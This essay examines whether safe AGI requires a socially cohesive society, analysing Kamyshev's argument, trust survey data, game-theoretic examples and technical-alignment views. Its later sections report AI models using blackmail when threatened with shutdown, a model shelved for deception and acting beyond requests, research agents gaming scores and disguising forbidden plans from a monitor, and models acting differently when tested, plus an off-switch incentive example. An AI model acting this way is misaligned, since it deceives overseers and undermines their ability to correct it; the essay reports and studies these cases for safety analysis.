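# Does safe AGI require a cohesive society, and what else would it require?

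## What is meant by social cohesion, safe AGI and a necessary condition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some writers, including Pasha Kamyshev, argue that people who do not trust or care about one another cannot give AGI good objectives, so safe AGI first requires a cohesive society, or at least a cohesive group of developers.

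How demanding this is depends heavily on who has to agree. If it is a few hundred engineers at one company, the problem is mostly one of management. If it is the citizens of a whole country, the United States may be decades away from qualifying. If it is everyone alive, it is hard to name a year in history when humanity would have qualified. It also matters when they have to agree. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that handing tasks to AI gets riskier as people do it more often, with more at stake and with less ability to check the result. A company that gives a film recommender a bad objective can change it the next week, but with AGI there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

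### Social cohesion

*Social Cohesion* (Moustakas, 2023) traces the idea to Ibn Khaldun, who argued in the fourteenth century that dynasties fall when they lose *asabiyyah*, a mix of unity and group consciousness. In his account, rulers come to care more about keeping their status than about keeping the group together, and a group with more *asabiyyah* replaces them.

In an influential 2006 article, the social scientists Chan, To and Chan defined social cohesion by attitudes and norms that include "trust, a sense of belonging and the willingness to participate and help", together with the behaviour that goes with them. Their definition covers both "horizontal" relations among people, such as trust in strangers, and "vertical" relations between people and institutions, such as trust in the courts or the government. *The social cohesion investment*, a study of communities during the COVID-19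 pandemic, starts from this definition.

Schiefer and van der Noll reviewed the rival definitions of social cohesion in 2017 and found six recurring elements: social relations, identification with a place or community, orientation towards the common good, shared values, equality, and quality of life. They kept the first three as the core and treated the other three as causes or results of cohesion. Many policy bodies disagree. The OECD, for example, includes well-being and the chance of upward mobility in its definition.

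There is a good reason to side with the narrow view. *Disentangling the Relationship Between Social Protection and Social Cohesion*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, notes that nobody can test whether inequality damages cohesion if low inequality is already part of what "cohesion" means. The same trap is waiting for anyone who writes about AI. Suppose "a cohesive society" included good institutions and a fair spread of power. Then "only a cohesive society can build safe AGI" would be half true by definition, and no evidence could bear on that half. So a group is cohesive to the degree that its members trust one another, feel they belong together and act for the common good. In a country, that includes trusting its institutions. (Kamyshev's own, looser version is how far each member acts for the welfare of the whole group.)

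People often confuse cohesion with things that resemble it, such as consensus on values. The sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that small traditional societies hold together because their members are alike, while modern ones hold together because people who do different work depend on each other. This interdependence does not require everyone to believe the same things. A widely used measure from the Bertelsmann Foundation counts acceptance of diversity as a component of cohesion. Agreement can also divide people. Moustakas observes that a whole society may share a belief in individualism that fits poorly with mutual help, and that a majority may unite around excluding a minority, which binds the majority for a while but does little for lasting cohesion.

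The ability to coordinate is also different from trust. Drivers who would never lend each other money still keep to the same side of the road. In *Americans' Trust in One Another*, a Pew Research Center essay, Silver, Keeter and colleagues (2025) say that trust makes it easier to work together, but they found that trusting people are only modestly more likely to attend community meetings or work with others on local problems.

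Obedience is also easy to mistake for cohesion, partly because some measures of cohesion include respect for social rules. In the same essay, 78% of Americans who trust most people said they would save water or electricity if officials asked, compared with 64% of those who do not. Trust seems to help, but most people without it said they would comply too, and in a frightened population almost everyone might.

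### Developers, a country, the world

Researchers usually measure trust with a single survey question, which asks whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful in dealing with people. Silver and colleagues report that the share of US adults who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. A very large Pew survey in 2023–24 also found 34%, so trust has fallen since 1972, but not recently.

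The measured level of trust depends heavily on the question's wording, so a report that a third of Americans trust most people and a report that over half do may well describe the same year. When Pew offered the blunter alternative that most people *cannot* be trusted, 55% of Americans chose trust in February 2025, up slightly from 52% in 2018, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025). Marquette Law School Poll's *Adults born before 1960 are the most trustful of other people* (2026), which also uses the blunter wording, reports 54% for 2026 and between 51% and 55% since 2021. Yet 82% of Marquette's respondents in June 2026 thought Americans' trust in one another was shrinking.

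Trust differs widely by age. In the 2026 polls, 77% of people born before 1960 said most people can be trusted, compared with 35% of those born in the 2000s. The younger group's figure was 23% in 2021, so young people are becoming more trusting. If the gap persists, average trust will tend to fall as older people die, which is how Silver and colleagues describe the long decline so far.

Trust in government has fallen much further than trust in neighbours and strangers. In Pew Research Center's long-running series (2025), 73% of Americans trusted the federal government in 1958 and 36% did at the end of 1974. By 2025, 17% trusted it to do right always or most of the time (Washington Examiner, *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points*, 2026, reporting Pew's data). Someone who thinks AGI needs a public that trusts its institutions should be more worried by the fall in trust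 in government than by the fall in trust in other people.

Trust has risen in some other countries and fallen in others. Between 2020 and 2025, it rose by 13 percentage points in Germany and 12 in Sweden, and fell by 6 in France, according to Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025). Across the 25 countries covered, the share of people who say most people can be trusted ranges from 14% in Turkey to 83% in Sweden.

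None of these numbers measures how cohesive the world is. Swedes who say that most people can be trusted are presumably thinking mostly of people they might meet. The citizens of twenty-five countries could trust their compatriots and still regard the other countries as enemies, so an average of the national scores wouldn't measure the world's cohesion either.

National surveys don't measure the cohesion of AI developers either, since their samples contain hardly any. But they do show that trust depends on the relationship. A June 2026 Marquette Law School Poll found that 79% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the people they work with, 34% in a stranger who strikes up a conversation, and 26% in federal elected officials such as members of Congress. This suggests that a close-knit team in a distrustful country is not unusual. However, "the developers" can mean one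 team or all the competing teams together, and colleagues who trust each other may not trust competing companies.

### How an AI gets its objectives

In Korinek and Balwit's account, the person or organisation in charge of an AI works out what it wants, conveys that to the AI, and relies on the AI to turn it into the right actions. Any of these steps can fail. A divided group most obviously struggles to work out what it wants, but division can also cause problems later, for instance if the people writing the instructions distrust the people checking the results.

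To build a chatbot or similar general-purpose model, the developer first trains a large network to predict text. The resulting model is very capable but has no very definite purpose. The developer then shapes its behaviour using some mix of preference data, a written specification and automatic scores.

Preference data are people's judgements about which of several answers is better. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick one. From many such picks a second model learns to give each answer a score, and the developer adjusts the main model until its answers score highly. A common method assumes that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

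1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If 60% of raters prefer A, its score comes out about 0.4 higher. If the raters split evenly, the scores are equal. This has a consequence for divided groups: two answers that everybody likes equally well get equal scores, and so do two answers over which half the raters are furious with the other half. Unless the developer records the disagreement separately, the score cannot distinguish a quarrel from a shrug.

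A model specification, also called a constitution, is a document in which the developer states how its AI should behave, such as what to refuse or whose instructions take priority. Staff can give it to raters as a guide or have another model grade answers against it. With a specification, disagreement has to come out during drafting, because someone must choose the wording, even if it is vague enough for everyone to accept.

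Automatic scoring involves no human judgement while it runs. A program checks whether code runs or whether the answer to a sum is correct, and training makes the behaviour that passes more likely. People exercise their judgement earlier, when they decide what to check. The same is true of many narrow AI systems, which are built for a single kind of task. A company that ranks posts in a news feed by how long users stay has chosen an objective, whether or not anyone there would describe it that way.

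In all these methods, the developer makes most of the decisions. Its staff write the raters' instructions and the specification, and choose the tests. Raters have some influence within those instructions. Businesses and users can add requests within the developer's limits, and governments can forbid certain things by law. People who are affected by the system but neither build nor use it have the least say, unless a government or the developer consults them.

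### The operator's goals and everyone else's

That last group is the reason for the central distinction in Korinek and Balwit's paper. An AI has *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effect on others. (This is close to what other writers call intent alignment, where an AI tries to do what its operator wants.) It has *social alignment* when its goals fit those of society at large, taking into account the interests of everyone it affects, not only the operator's.

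They illustrate the difference with two invented developers. Ted wants a program that screens job applicants without racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The program infers race anyway from names, addresses and schools, and its choices are biased, so it fails at direct alignment. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, and carries on after learning that it is sharply increasing political polarization. His system does what he wants, so it is directly aligned, but it fails at social alignment.

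Cohesion probably wouldn't have helped Ted. He already wanted the right thing, and a town full of people who loved one another could have made the same mistake. Mark is a better case for the cohesion argument, since he might have stopped if he had cared about the people his product was dividing. But he might also have stopped because the law required it. Korinek and Balwit emphasize governance of that kind, meaning norms and rules that mediate between what an individual wants and what is good for the group.

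An AGI is safe when it stays within its operators' control and does not serve them in ways that are ruinous for everybody else. This requires direct alignment and at least minimal social alignment. A more ambitious standard would require the AGI to pursue what is best for society as a whole. The choice matters a lot for the cohesion argument, because people who cannot agree on the best society may still agree that they would rather not be killed or enslaved. Korinek and Balwit regard ideal social alignment as unattainable in practice and settle for a *partial ordering*, which ranks some outcomes above others and leaves the remaining pairs unranked. Safe AGI requires less agreement if it can leave more pairs unranked.

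### How strong is the claim?

A necessary condition is something without which the outcome cannot occur. People who say that safe AGI "requires" cohesion may mean exactly that, or they may mean something a good deal weaker. With P(safe | cohesive) for the chance of safe AGI if the relevant group is cohesive, and P(safe | divided) for the chance if it is not, the possible meanings look like this:

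- Safe AGI is impossible without cohesion: P(safe | divided) = 0.
- Safe AGI is much less likely without cohesion: P(safe | divided) is above zero but far below P(safe | cohesive), say 5% against 50%.
- Cohesion merely helps: P(safe | cohesive) is somewhat higher, say 50% against 45%.

Even if safe AGI is impossible without a cohesive society, cohesion might not be enough. P(safe | cohesive) could also be tiny if nobody knows how to avoid Ted's kind of mistake.

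A single safe AGI built by a group whose members distrust one another would refute the claim that safe AGI is impossible without cohesion. Successes by cohesive groups would not prove the claim, however many there were, because divided groups might have done just as well. No AGI yet has a long record of safety, so for now the evidence has to be indirect. The most useful evidence would be a case where divided people agreed on a good objective for some other powerful and dangerous thing, and then kept to it. That would weaken the usual reason for believing the claim, although a defender could still reply that AGI is different. A defender could also conclude from any success that the group must have been cohesive after all, so researchers should measure the group's cohesion before the outcome is known.

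A single counterexample would not refute the claim that safe AGI is *much less likely* without cohesion, just as one lifelong smoker who lives to ninety-five does not refute the claim that smoking shortens lives. Refuting it would require comparing many groups that differ in cohesion but are otherwise alike, and such groups are hard to find. In a 25-country survey by Pew Research Center, the median share who trust most people was 59% in the high-income countries and 27% in the middle-income ones. If trusting countries govern a technology better, their wealth may be the reason. If distrustful groups do about as well as trusting ones after accounting for such differences, that would be evidence against the claim.

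The claim that cohesion merely helps is the hardest to refute, because a small effect would be hard to rule out with almost any data. Refuting it would take good evidence that cohesion makes no difference, or that it makes things worse, perhaps because people in a close group keep their doubts to themselves. The claim also has the least demanding consequences for policy. If safe AGI is impossible without cohesion, the sensible policy is to hold off building it until trust recovers, which could take a generation or more, judging by the gap in trust between older and younger Americans. If cohesion only helps, efforts to strengthen it have to compete with better testing and better law for money and attention, and they might well be given lower priority.

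## The argument that only a cohesive group can give AGI good objectives

Pasha Kamyshev, who has worked for search engine and social media companies, published the argument in six posts on the forum LessWrong in the autumn of 2022. Most of the series is about narrow AI, especially the programs that rank posts in news feeds. Kamyshev thinks these programs are already wearing down Western societies, and that a society in that condition will not manage to build a safe AGI. The last post, *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 6/6* (2022), discusses remedies, including TrustRank, a ranking algorithm he was developing in the hope that feeds would promote ideas that bring people together.

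### Cohesion as concern for others

Kamyshev admits that social cohesion has no agreed formal definition, so he offers one that borrows from the way researchers describe AI agents. Two agents are cohesive when each acts as if the other's utility were part of its own concern, where "utility" is a number for how well things go from someone's point of view. A group is cohesive to the extent that its members act to maximize the group's total utility. One way to write this is that a person who gets *u* from an outcome, while the other person gets *v*, tries to make

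u + a·v

as large as possible. At a = 0 the two people ignore each other's interests. At a = 1 each counts the other's gains as fully as their own, and if they also agree on what each of them gains, they will always want the same outcome.

Caring about people is different from trusting them. Divorced parents may want the best for each other and still not trust each other to choose a school. Kamyshev also stretches his own definition when he says cohesion can be high in a society where unrelated people have a strong sense of "playing by the rules" and trade readily, since traders can keep their contracts without caring about each other.

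The idea that cohesion decides the fate of nations comes from Ibn Khaldun. In *The Muqaddimah*, he describes desert peoples who own little and share both hardship and glory. Their "group feeling" (*asabiyyah*) lets them conquer larger and richer populations. The conquerors' children get used to luxury, while one ruler claims the glory that everyone used to share. By the third generation, group feeling is gone and people rely on the ruler to defend them. Ibn Khaldun counts forty years to a generation, so a dynasty lasts about 120 years, or somewhat longer if nobody attacks it.

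Kamyshev attributes a different figure to him, about 250 years, and points out that the United States reaches that age in 2026. But the number matches one from Sir John Glubb, a British army officer who set out a theory of how great nations rise and decline in *The Fate of Empires and Search for Survival*. Glubb's summary, reproduced on the blog Isegoria, gives 250 years as the average length of national greatness. It also lists a series of ages, from pioneers to decadence, much like the one in Kamyshev's first post. The mistake does little harm to Kamyshev's argument, since he says the exact number is not essential.

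More importantly, Ibn Khaldun was explaining who takes power, not who uses it well. His first generation is "brave and rapacious", and its members are loyal to one another, not to the people they conquer. He also thought that lands with many strong group feelings were hard to govern, because every group believes it is strong enough to rebel. Egypt had very little group feeling, just "a sultan and subjects", and he considered royal authority there especially peaceful. If his account applies to AI, we might expect a cohesive developer to beat its rivals, but we would have no particular reason to expect it to be kind to everyone else.

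### From divided developers to a dangerous AGI

The argument itself has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers who are divided cannot agree on what is good for the people who will use their product.
2. They still want to build something together, so they settle on an objective that is easy to measure.
3. Easily measured objectives part from human good when a system pursues them hard.
4. AI with such objectives divides people further, including the people who will build the next AI.
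5. Therefore AGI "has to be designed by a group with high social cohesion".

Kamyshev calls the objective in the second premise a *coordination point*, meaning a goal that a group settles on because all its members can accept it, whether or not it is good. Engineers who disagree about politics, religion and how people should spend their time can still agree on whether minutes per user went up. He also argues that developers who feel no solidarity with their users will not mind much if the metric hurts those users. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a team could care deeply about its users but be unable to agree on what is good for them.

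The third premise is that pursuing a metric can be harmless at first and become harmful as the pursuit continues. When a company first tries to make its site habit-forming, it may only fix bugs and tidy the pages, which is good for everyone. Later the easy improvements run out, and the remaining ways to keep people on the site are worse. In Kamyshev's account, Facebook fought game-invitation spam, then clickbait, then fake news, then misinformation, but never replaced engagement as the underlying objective. With AGI he fears a *lock-in*, in which the system keeps maximizing its original metric indefinitely. If the metric depends on people being alive and looking at a screen, the AGI could maximize it by keeping them that way, possibly for thousands of years.

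The fourth premise turns the argument into a loop. Kamyshev thinks feeds promote "wedge issues", topics that split a population, because controversy keeps people engaged. Developers read the feeds too, and he argues that what they admire depends heavily on what earlier algorithms promoted. The loop needs this step because, if developers were immune, AI could divide the public without making developers any less able to agree.

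Kamyshev's best illustration is the difference between feeds and search engines. Success for a search engine means that someone quickly clicks on a result and does not come back, while success for a feed means that they stay. He believes this makes search far better for people's mental health.

This example shows why the choice of objective matters, but it fits poorly with the first two premises. Whether someone comes back to the results page is about as easy to measure as time on site, and the same country produced both kinds of company within a few years. Kamyshev gives some of the credit to how search companies are organized, such as having separate teams for ranking and advertising. He thinks social media companies could have copied this or charged a subscription. If so, better management might have been enough, even if the engineers were no more cohesive. He could reply that only people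 who cared about users would have organized a company that way, but competition for impatient searchers seems just as likely an explanation.

### Whose cohesion, and how necessary?

The premises don't support a claim as strong as "has to be designed". In his next sentence, Kamyshev writes that a group without cohesion is *likely* to choose objectives that run against human good, and in his second post he calls cohesion only "likely necessary" and adds that more is needed. Both statements are consistent with safe AGI being much less likely, but still possible, without cohesion.

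He also assumes what he needs to show at one point. He writes that failure to align AGI by 2070 will be fairly strong evidence that social cohesion has reached the point of collapse. But people could also fail because the technical problem is very hard, and the failure alone would not be enough to tell which explanation was right.

The group that has to be cohesive changes during the series. The second post is about software developers in "socially incohesive civilizations". The fifth is about the group that designs AGI, then about whole nations, none of which Kamyshev considers cohesive enough to be immune. He connects the two by saying that society must defend itself against narrow AI so that a cohesive group of designers can exist. On this reading, good objectives depend directly on the developers' cohesion, and society's cohesion matters because the developers come from society.

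A cohesive group probably does not need a cohesive society around it. Kamyshev explains civil wars as fights between highly cohesive clusters inside a nation that is not cohesive, so on his account divided nations can contain united groups. In *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 6/6* he also mentions suggestions that a small cohesive core could "reboot" the good parts of the West after a collapse, perhaps as a network state (roughly, an online community that goes on to found a state of its own). A group that could do that could presumably also staff a laboratory. American polling supports this too, since Americans trust their colleagues far more than they trust strangers.

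However, a smaller group of developers may care about one another but not about anybody else. Kamyshev complains that TikTok's developers feel no solidarity with the citizens of other countries, and an American team that cared deeply about other Americans could have the same failing. AGI would probably affect people in other countries too. If concern for others is what makes the objective good, then the developers have to care about more or less everyone, which demands much more than cohesion within their group.

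### Two factions with a veto

A small invented example shows which parts of the argument hold up. Two factions at a company have to choose an objective for their AI. X and Y are rival ideas of what is good for users, and M is time on site. The numbers are what each choice is worth to each party:

| | X | Y | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Faction 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Users | 8 | 8 | 2 |

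Both factions have a veto, and if they cannot agree they build nothing, which is worth 0 to everyone. Faction 1 gains nothing from Y, so it blocks Y in the hope of something better. Faction 2 blocks X for the same reason. Both prefer M to nothing, so they settle on M, although it is nobody's first choice. Users get 2 when they could have had 8, even though nobody was stupid or malicious.

Now suppose each faction adds the other's payoff to its own with weight *a*, as in Kamyshev's definition. Faction 1 then values Y at 0 + 10a and M at 4 + 4a, so it accepts Y over M when

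10a > 4 + 4a, which means a > 2/3.

The same goes for faction 2 and X. Once *a* exceeds 2/3, each faction prefers the other's favourite to time on site, and users get 8 whichever favourite the factions choose.

So cohesion can protect the users, as Kamyshev says, but the threshold is high. At a = 1/2, faction 1 values M at 6 and Y at only 5, so a fairly friendly team builds the same product as a hostile one. Many people would count a brother's gains at more than two-thirds of their own, but I doubt many would do so for a colleague on the other side of a culture war.

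Concern for the users works equally well. If the factions ignore each other but each adds the users' payoff with weight *b*, faction 1 values Y at 8*b* and M at 4 + 2*b*, and again accepts Y when *b* > 2/3. With both kinds of concern, the condition is *a* + *b* > 2/3. Factions that strongly dislike each other may therefore still choose well if both care about the users. Mutual concern alone helps users only because X and Y are good for them. If X and Y were worth 1 each to users, factions that came to care about each other would leave users worse off than before.

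The factions can also do better than M without caring about anyone else. They can agree to toss a coin between X and Y and be bound by the result. Each faction then expects (10 + 0)/2 = 5, compared with the 4 it gets from M, and users get 8 whether the coin picks X or Y.

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen for M. If M is worth *m* to each faction, mutual concern works when a > m/(10 − m), and that threshold is below 1 only if *m* is less than 5. The coin toss works under the same condition. So whenever the factions could escape M by caring about each other no more than they care about themselves, they could also escape it by tossing a coin.

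The difficulty is that the factions must be bound by the coin toss. The losing faction has 0 afterwards and would want to use its veto again, so something has to stop it, such as a contract, a boss or its own sense of fair play. Kamyshev could call a group that honours a coin toss cohesive, and his remark about playing by the rules suggests that he would. But then a group could count as cohesive if its members merely kept their agreements without caring about each other, and the claim that AGI requires cohesion would be much less demanding. His own proposals also lean towards rules. In *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 6/6*, he is suspicious of any ranking algorithm with an "optimization nature" and prefers a "contractual nature".

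Kamyshev's better reply is that real factions may hate each other's goals. If Y is worth −10 to faction 1, and X is worth −10 to faction 2, the coin toss is worth 0 to each and they go back to M. Adding mutual concern afterwards doesn't help, because *a* would have to exceed 2⅓. It would help if the factions hated each other's goals less to begin with, and a cohesive group probably has fewer such hatreds.

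### Kamyshev's forecasts

Kamyshev puts the chance that Western civilization collapses at 31% by 2033 and 92% by 2070. He defines collapse as hyperinflation, civil war or life expectancy falling below 65. These figures imply an annual risk of a little over 3% until 2033 and nearly 6% after that.

Kamyshev attaches different conditions to these numbers in different places. At the start of the series, the 31% applies if nobody aligns narrow AI, and the 92% applies if nobody aligns narrow or general AI. Later in the same post, the 92% applies even if AGI never arrives, as long as unaligned narrow AI keeps improving. In the third post, 31% is the chance of hyperinflation alone, "without any conditions", with about 5% for civil war and 3% for the fall in life expectancy. These statements are hard to reconcile. If the unconditional chance of hyperinflation is 31%, and the chance of any collapse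 is also 31% when nobody aligns narrow AI, then either aligning narrow AI would not reduce the risk of hyperinflation or Kamyshev is certain that nobody will do it in time.

He reaches such high numbers partly because he thinks that algorithms reduce cohesion, that nothing comparable increases it, and that collapse is therefore inevitable. But trust has recently risen in Germany and Sweden, where social media is widely used.

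If people build unaligned AGI, he estimates a more than 35% chance that humanity goes extinct or loses much of its potential by 2070, including about a 15% chance of extinction. We can't learn much from these forecasts about whether safe AGI requires cohesion, because he doesn't estimate the chance of safe AGI from either a cohesive group or a divided one.

The posts were not popular on LessWrong, where readers vote posts up or down. Their recorded scores range from 2 to 9 points. One commenter did not think the posts were great but was puzzled that readers had downvoted them so heavily. Votes are a poor guide to whether an argument is sound, and the politics may have put readers off. Kamyshev suggests, for example, that government departments will use AI to radicalize their own citizens. The discussion under the last post is mostly about Elon Musk and Twitter, so it did little to test the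 claim about AGI.

### A misaligned civilization

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a writer and speaker on global risks, also traces dangerous AI to the society that builds it, but puts less weight on how developers feel about each other. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, an essay that applies his ideas to AI, describes his view that AI risk, great-power war and environmental damage share roots in economic structures and culture. This shared predicament is the "metacrisis". He thinks civilization has always been misaligned with human values. His evidence includes wars over resources in which losses exceeded gains, the shift to farming, which he believes made people less healthy, and the overfarming and deforestation that he blames for the collapse of several ancient cultures.

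In this account, competition causes much of the harm. A company that refuses to maximize time on site may lose its users and advertisers to a competitor that maximizes it, even if everyone at the first company cares about the public. Cohesion inside one developer would then achieve little unless its competitors also held back, which is a serious problem for the small-group version of Kamyshev's argument.

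Schmachtenberger expects civilization to drift towards one of two bad ends. Either people keep failing to coordinate until there is a catastrophe, or someone gathers enough power to force them to coordinate, and uses surveillance and perhaps AI to stay in charge. He hopes for a "third attractor" (an attractor is a state towards which a system tends to move), in which people would solve their coordination problems through better collective decisions, without a dictator. He points to Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy as a start. But the essay adds that this probably requires "cultural enlightenment", which sounds at least as hard to achieve as cohesion.

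Many people who work on AI governance would reject the premise, because they think modern industrial civilization has on balance made life better. Schmachtenberger replies that longer lives have not meant better ones, and that stories of progress leave out side effects such as the growing risk of catastrophe. His historical cases also give reason to doubt that cohesion is enough. He lists Easter Island among the cultures that ruined their own environment, and if he is right, a small society whose members depended heavily on one another still failed to pursue its own long-term good.

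### AGI as an amplifier

Schmachtenberger assumes there are core human values for civilization to be misaligned with. Sornette, Lera and Wu argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) that humanity has no coherent objective to give an AI beyond surviving and avoiding suffering. They appeal to a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose three people rank three policies, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. Arrow proved that, with at least three options, one person's preferences always prevail under any rule for combining rankings that always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options only by how people rank those two.

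Arrow's theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any way they like. In a group that was perfectly cohesive by Kamyshev's definition, everyone would rank outcomes by the group's total utility, so their rankings would be identical as long as they agreed on what each person gained. Arrow's result is therefore a problem for divided groups in particular, which supports Kamyshev's argument. But no large society has come close to that ideal of cohesion.

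According to Sornette and colleagues, societies have survived their contradictions because everything moved slowly. Countries could pursue incompatible goals for decades, and the damage usually stayed local. AGI would speed up decisions and tie economies and governments more closely together, so old conflicts would become acute before institutions could adapt. They compare this with the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another within milliseconds caused extreme market swings without any program needing to be hostile.

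Sornette and colleagues also describe how an AI can pick up society's conflicts from its training data, a route that Kamyshev's argument leaves out. Language models learn from an enormous record of human behaviour, which contains threats and extortion as well as kindness. In simulated tests by the AI company Anthropic, many leading models used blackmail or other harmful tactics when they faced conflicting goals or a threat to their continued operation. Sornette and colleagues think the models were reproducing what people often do when they have leverage and few alternatives. They argue that training models on human ratings makes cooperative behaviour more likely but does not erase the other behaviour they learned.

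If that is right, a cohesive team could agree on an excellent objective and still build a model that had learned how to blackmail people. A newly united society would have the same problem, because its models would learn from the same existing writing. The paper offers this as an interpretation of other people's tests and reports no experiment comparing it with other explanations, such as training that rewards models for reaching their goals by any means that work.

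Without asking society to unite, Sornette and colleagues call for limits on how fast and how widely companies deploy AI, rules on liability and competition, and compulsory delays before irreversible AI-driven decisions. Finance, aviation and nuclear command already accept such delays despite intense competition. Sornette and colleagues also grant that people share one aim, the survival of humanity, though they think it cannot settle most trade-offs. That aim may be enough for the modest standard of safety, which only requires people to rule out disasters. But Sornette and colleagues do not explain how societies with such contradictory aims would agree to slow down.

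## The view that the technical problem comes first

Many AI safety researchers think the technical problem of building safe AGI is much harder than the social one. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful AI reliably pursue *any* chosen objective, so it makes little difference whether the people choosing the objective get along.

### Two engineering problems

The bluntest version of this view holds that everyone will die if engineers learn to build an AI far more capable than people before they learn how to align it. If they solve alignment first, everyone gets a future so good that it hardly matters who was in charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the pessimistic half of this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers cannot choose what an AI ends up wanting, because they grow it by training instead of designing it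 piece by piece.

On this view, the people racing to build AGI are mistaken about their own interests, because they would die along with everyone else. Someone needs to explain the danger to them rather than defeat them as enemies. Even people who hate each other will work together against a danger that threatens them both, once they notice it.

The argument depends on how people compare the good outcomes, however. Suppose two companies are equally likely to build AGI first, and there is a 50% chance that it will be aligned. The head of one company values a good future under her own company at 100, a good future under the rival at 100 − *d*, and extinction at 0. Rushing would raise her chance of being first to 70%, but lower the chance of alignment by *r*. She does better by rushing if

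(0.5 − r)(100 − 0.3d) > 0.5(100 − 0.5d).

If she barely minds who wins, say d = 5, rushing is worthwhile only if it reduces safety by less than about half a percentage point. If she dreads the rival's victory, say d = 80, she would accept a reduction of as much as 10 points. The head of the other company can reason the same way, and if both rush, neither gains an advantage and the risk is higher for everybody. So hostility between developers can make the technical problem harder to solve in time, even if they all understand it perfectly.

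Some people who expect superintelligent AI also reject the assumption that a good future follows once AI is aligned. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes this "all or nothing" assumption as common and argues against it.

### Intent alignment and correctability

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, calls an AI *intent-aligned* if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An intent-aligned assistant may still cause an accident because it misunderstands a request or knows too little chemistry.

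Developers can miss this target in two ways. They may train for the wrong thing, as when raters reward answers that merely sound right. Researchers call this a problem of *outer* alignment. Even when developers train for the right thing, the model may learn something else that earned the same score, which is a problem of *inner* alignment. For example, if every training task that ended with a tidy report also ended with the work done, the model may have learned to write tidy reports rather than to do the work.

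A related goal is *corrigibility*, which means that an AI lets its operators retrain it or switch it off, and does not mislead them about whether they need to. Many other mistakes would then be survivable, because people could find and fix them.

Pursuing a goal tends to make an AI harder to correct. Suppose an AI's objective gives it 100 points for finishing a task and 0 if someone switches it off first, and there is a 10% chance that someone will. With a working switch, the AI can expect 0.9 × 100 = 90 points. With the switch disabled, it can expect 100, so it does better by disabling the switch if doing so loses it fewer than 10 points. The designer could also give it 100 points for being switched off. The AI would then gain nothing by disabling the switch, but it would also have no reason to keep the switch working. Giving it 110 points would be worse, because the AI would do best by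 getting people to switch it off, perhaps by frightening them.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that power and resources help with almost any goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend it against two objections in *Misalignment or misuse?*. The first is that seizing enormous power is difficult and may serve an AI's goal little better than acquiring a moderate amount. They reply that it might not be very difficult for an AI much more capable than people, and that an open-ended goal such as maximizing pleasure, unlike the goal of having fun tonight, always leaves a use for more resources. The second objection is that AGI may turn out to be a bundle of habits with no single goal. They reply that planning is so useful that an AGI would probably be able to do it, and that a system that plans would discover that power is useful. They call the argument credible but not yet established.

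If safety only requires AI to follow instructions and accept correction, a divided society has much less to agree on. Drivers can agree that cars should have working brakes without agreeing on where to go. Kamyshev's developers have to agree on what is good for their users, but the makers of an obedient AI could let users decide much of that for themselves. The most pessimistic researchers ask for even less than obedience and would count an AGI that left any survivors as a success.

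### Clear rules that models break

Few people would dispute that an AI should tell the truth about what it has done. If disagreement about values were the main obstacle to safe AGI, models should at least do this.

CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that it was also willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. OpenAI's standard was evidently clear enough to fail a model by, but having that standard did not enable the company to train a model that met it in time.

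It is harder to judge how far the failure was purely technical. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had already launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that month. People set that pace, and a slower one might have left more time to find the cause.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment that measured a similar problem in AI agents doing alignment research. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had to train a smaller model out of one bad habit, such as flattering users. The agent proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. Explicit rules prohibited, for example, training on the test data or copying answers from a stronger model, and an AI monitor read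 the agents' code before each run.

The researchers later searched the records of 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would give it a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent made training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. (Some cases involved more than one offence.)

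These are small numbers, and many human scientists have rerun an experiment until it gave a good result. The eight attempts to fool the reviewer, half a percent of the total, are more worrying, because a system that misdescribes its work is hard to correct. The true number may be higher. Claude Opus 4.8 did the final review of the suspected cases and was also the model under review, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

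Tests may also become less informative as models improve. In a November 2026 lecture, Christiano said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tests will show misbehaviour only 1% of the time, and more agreement about the rules would not correct that figure.

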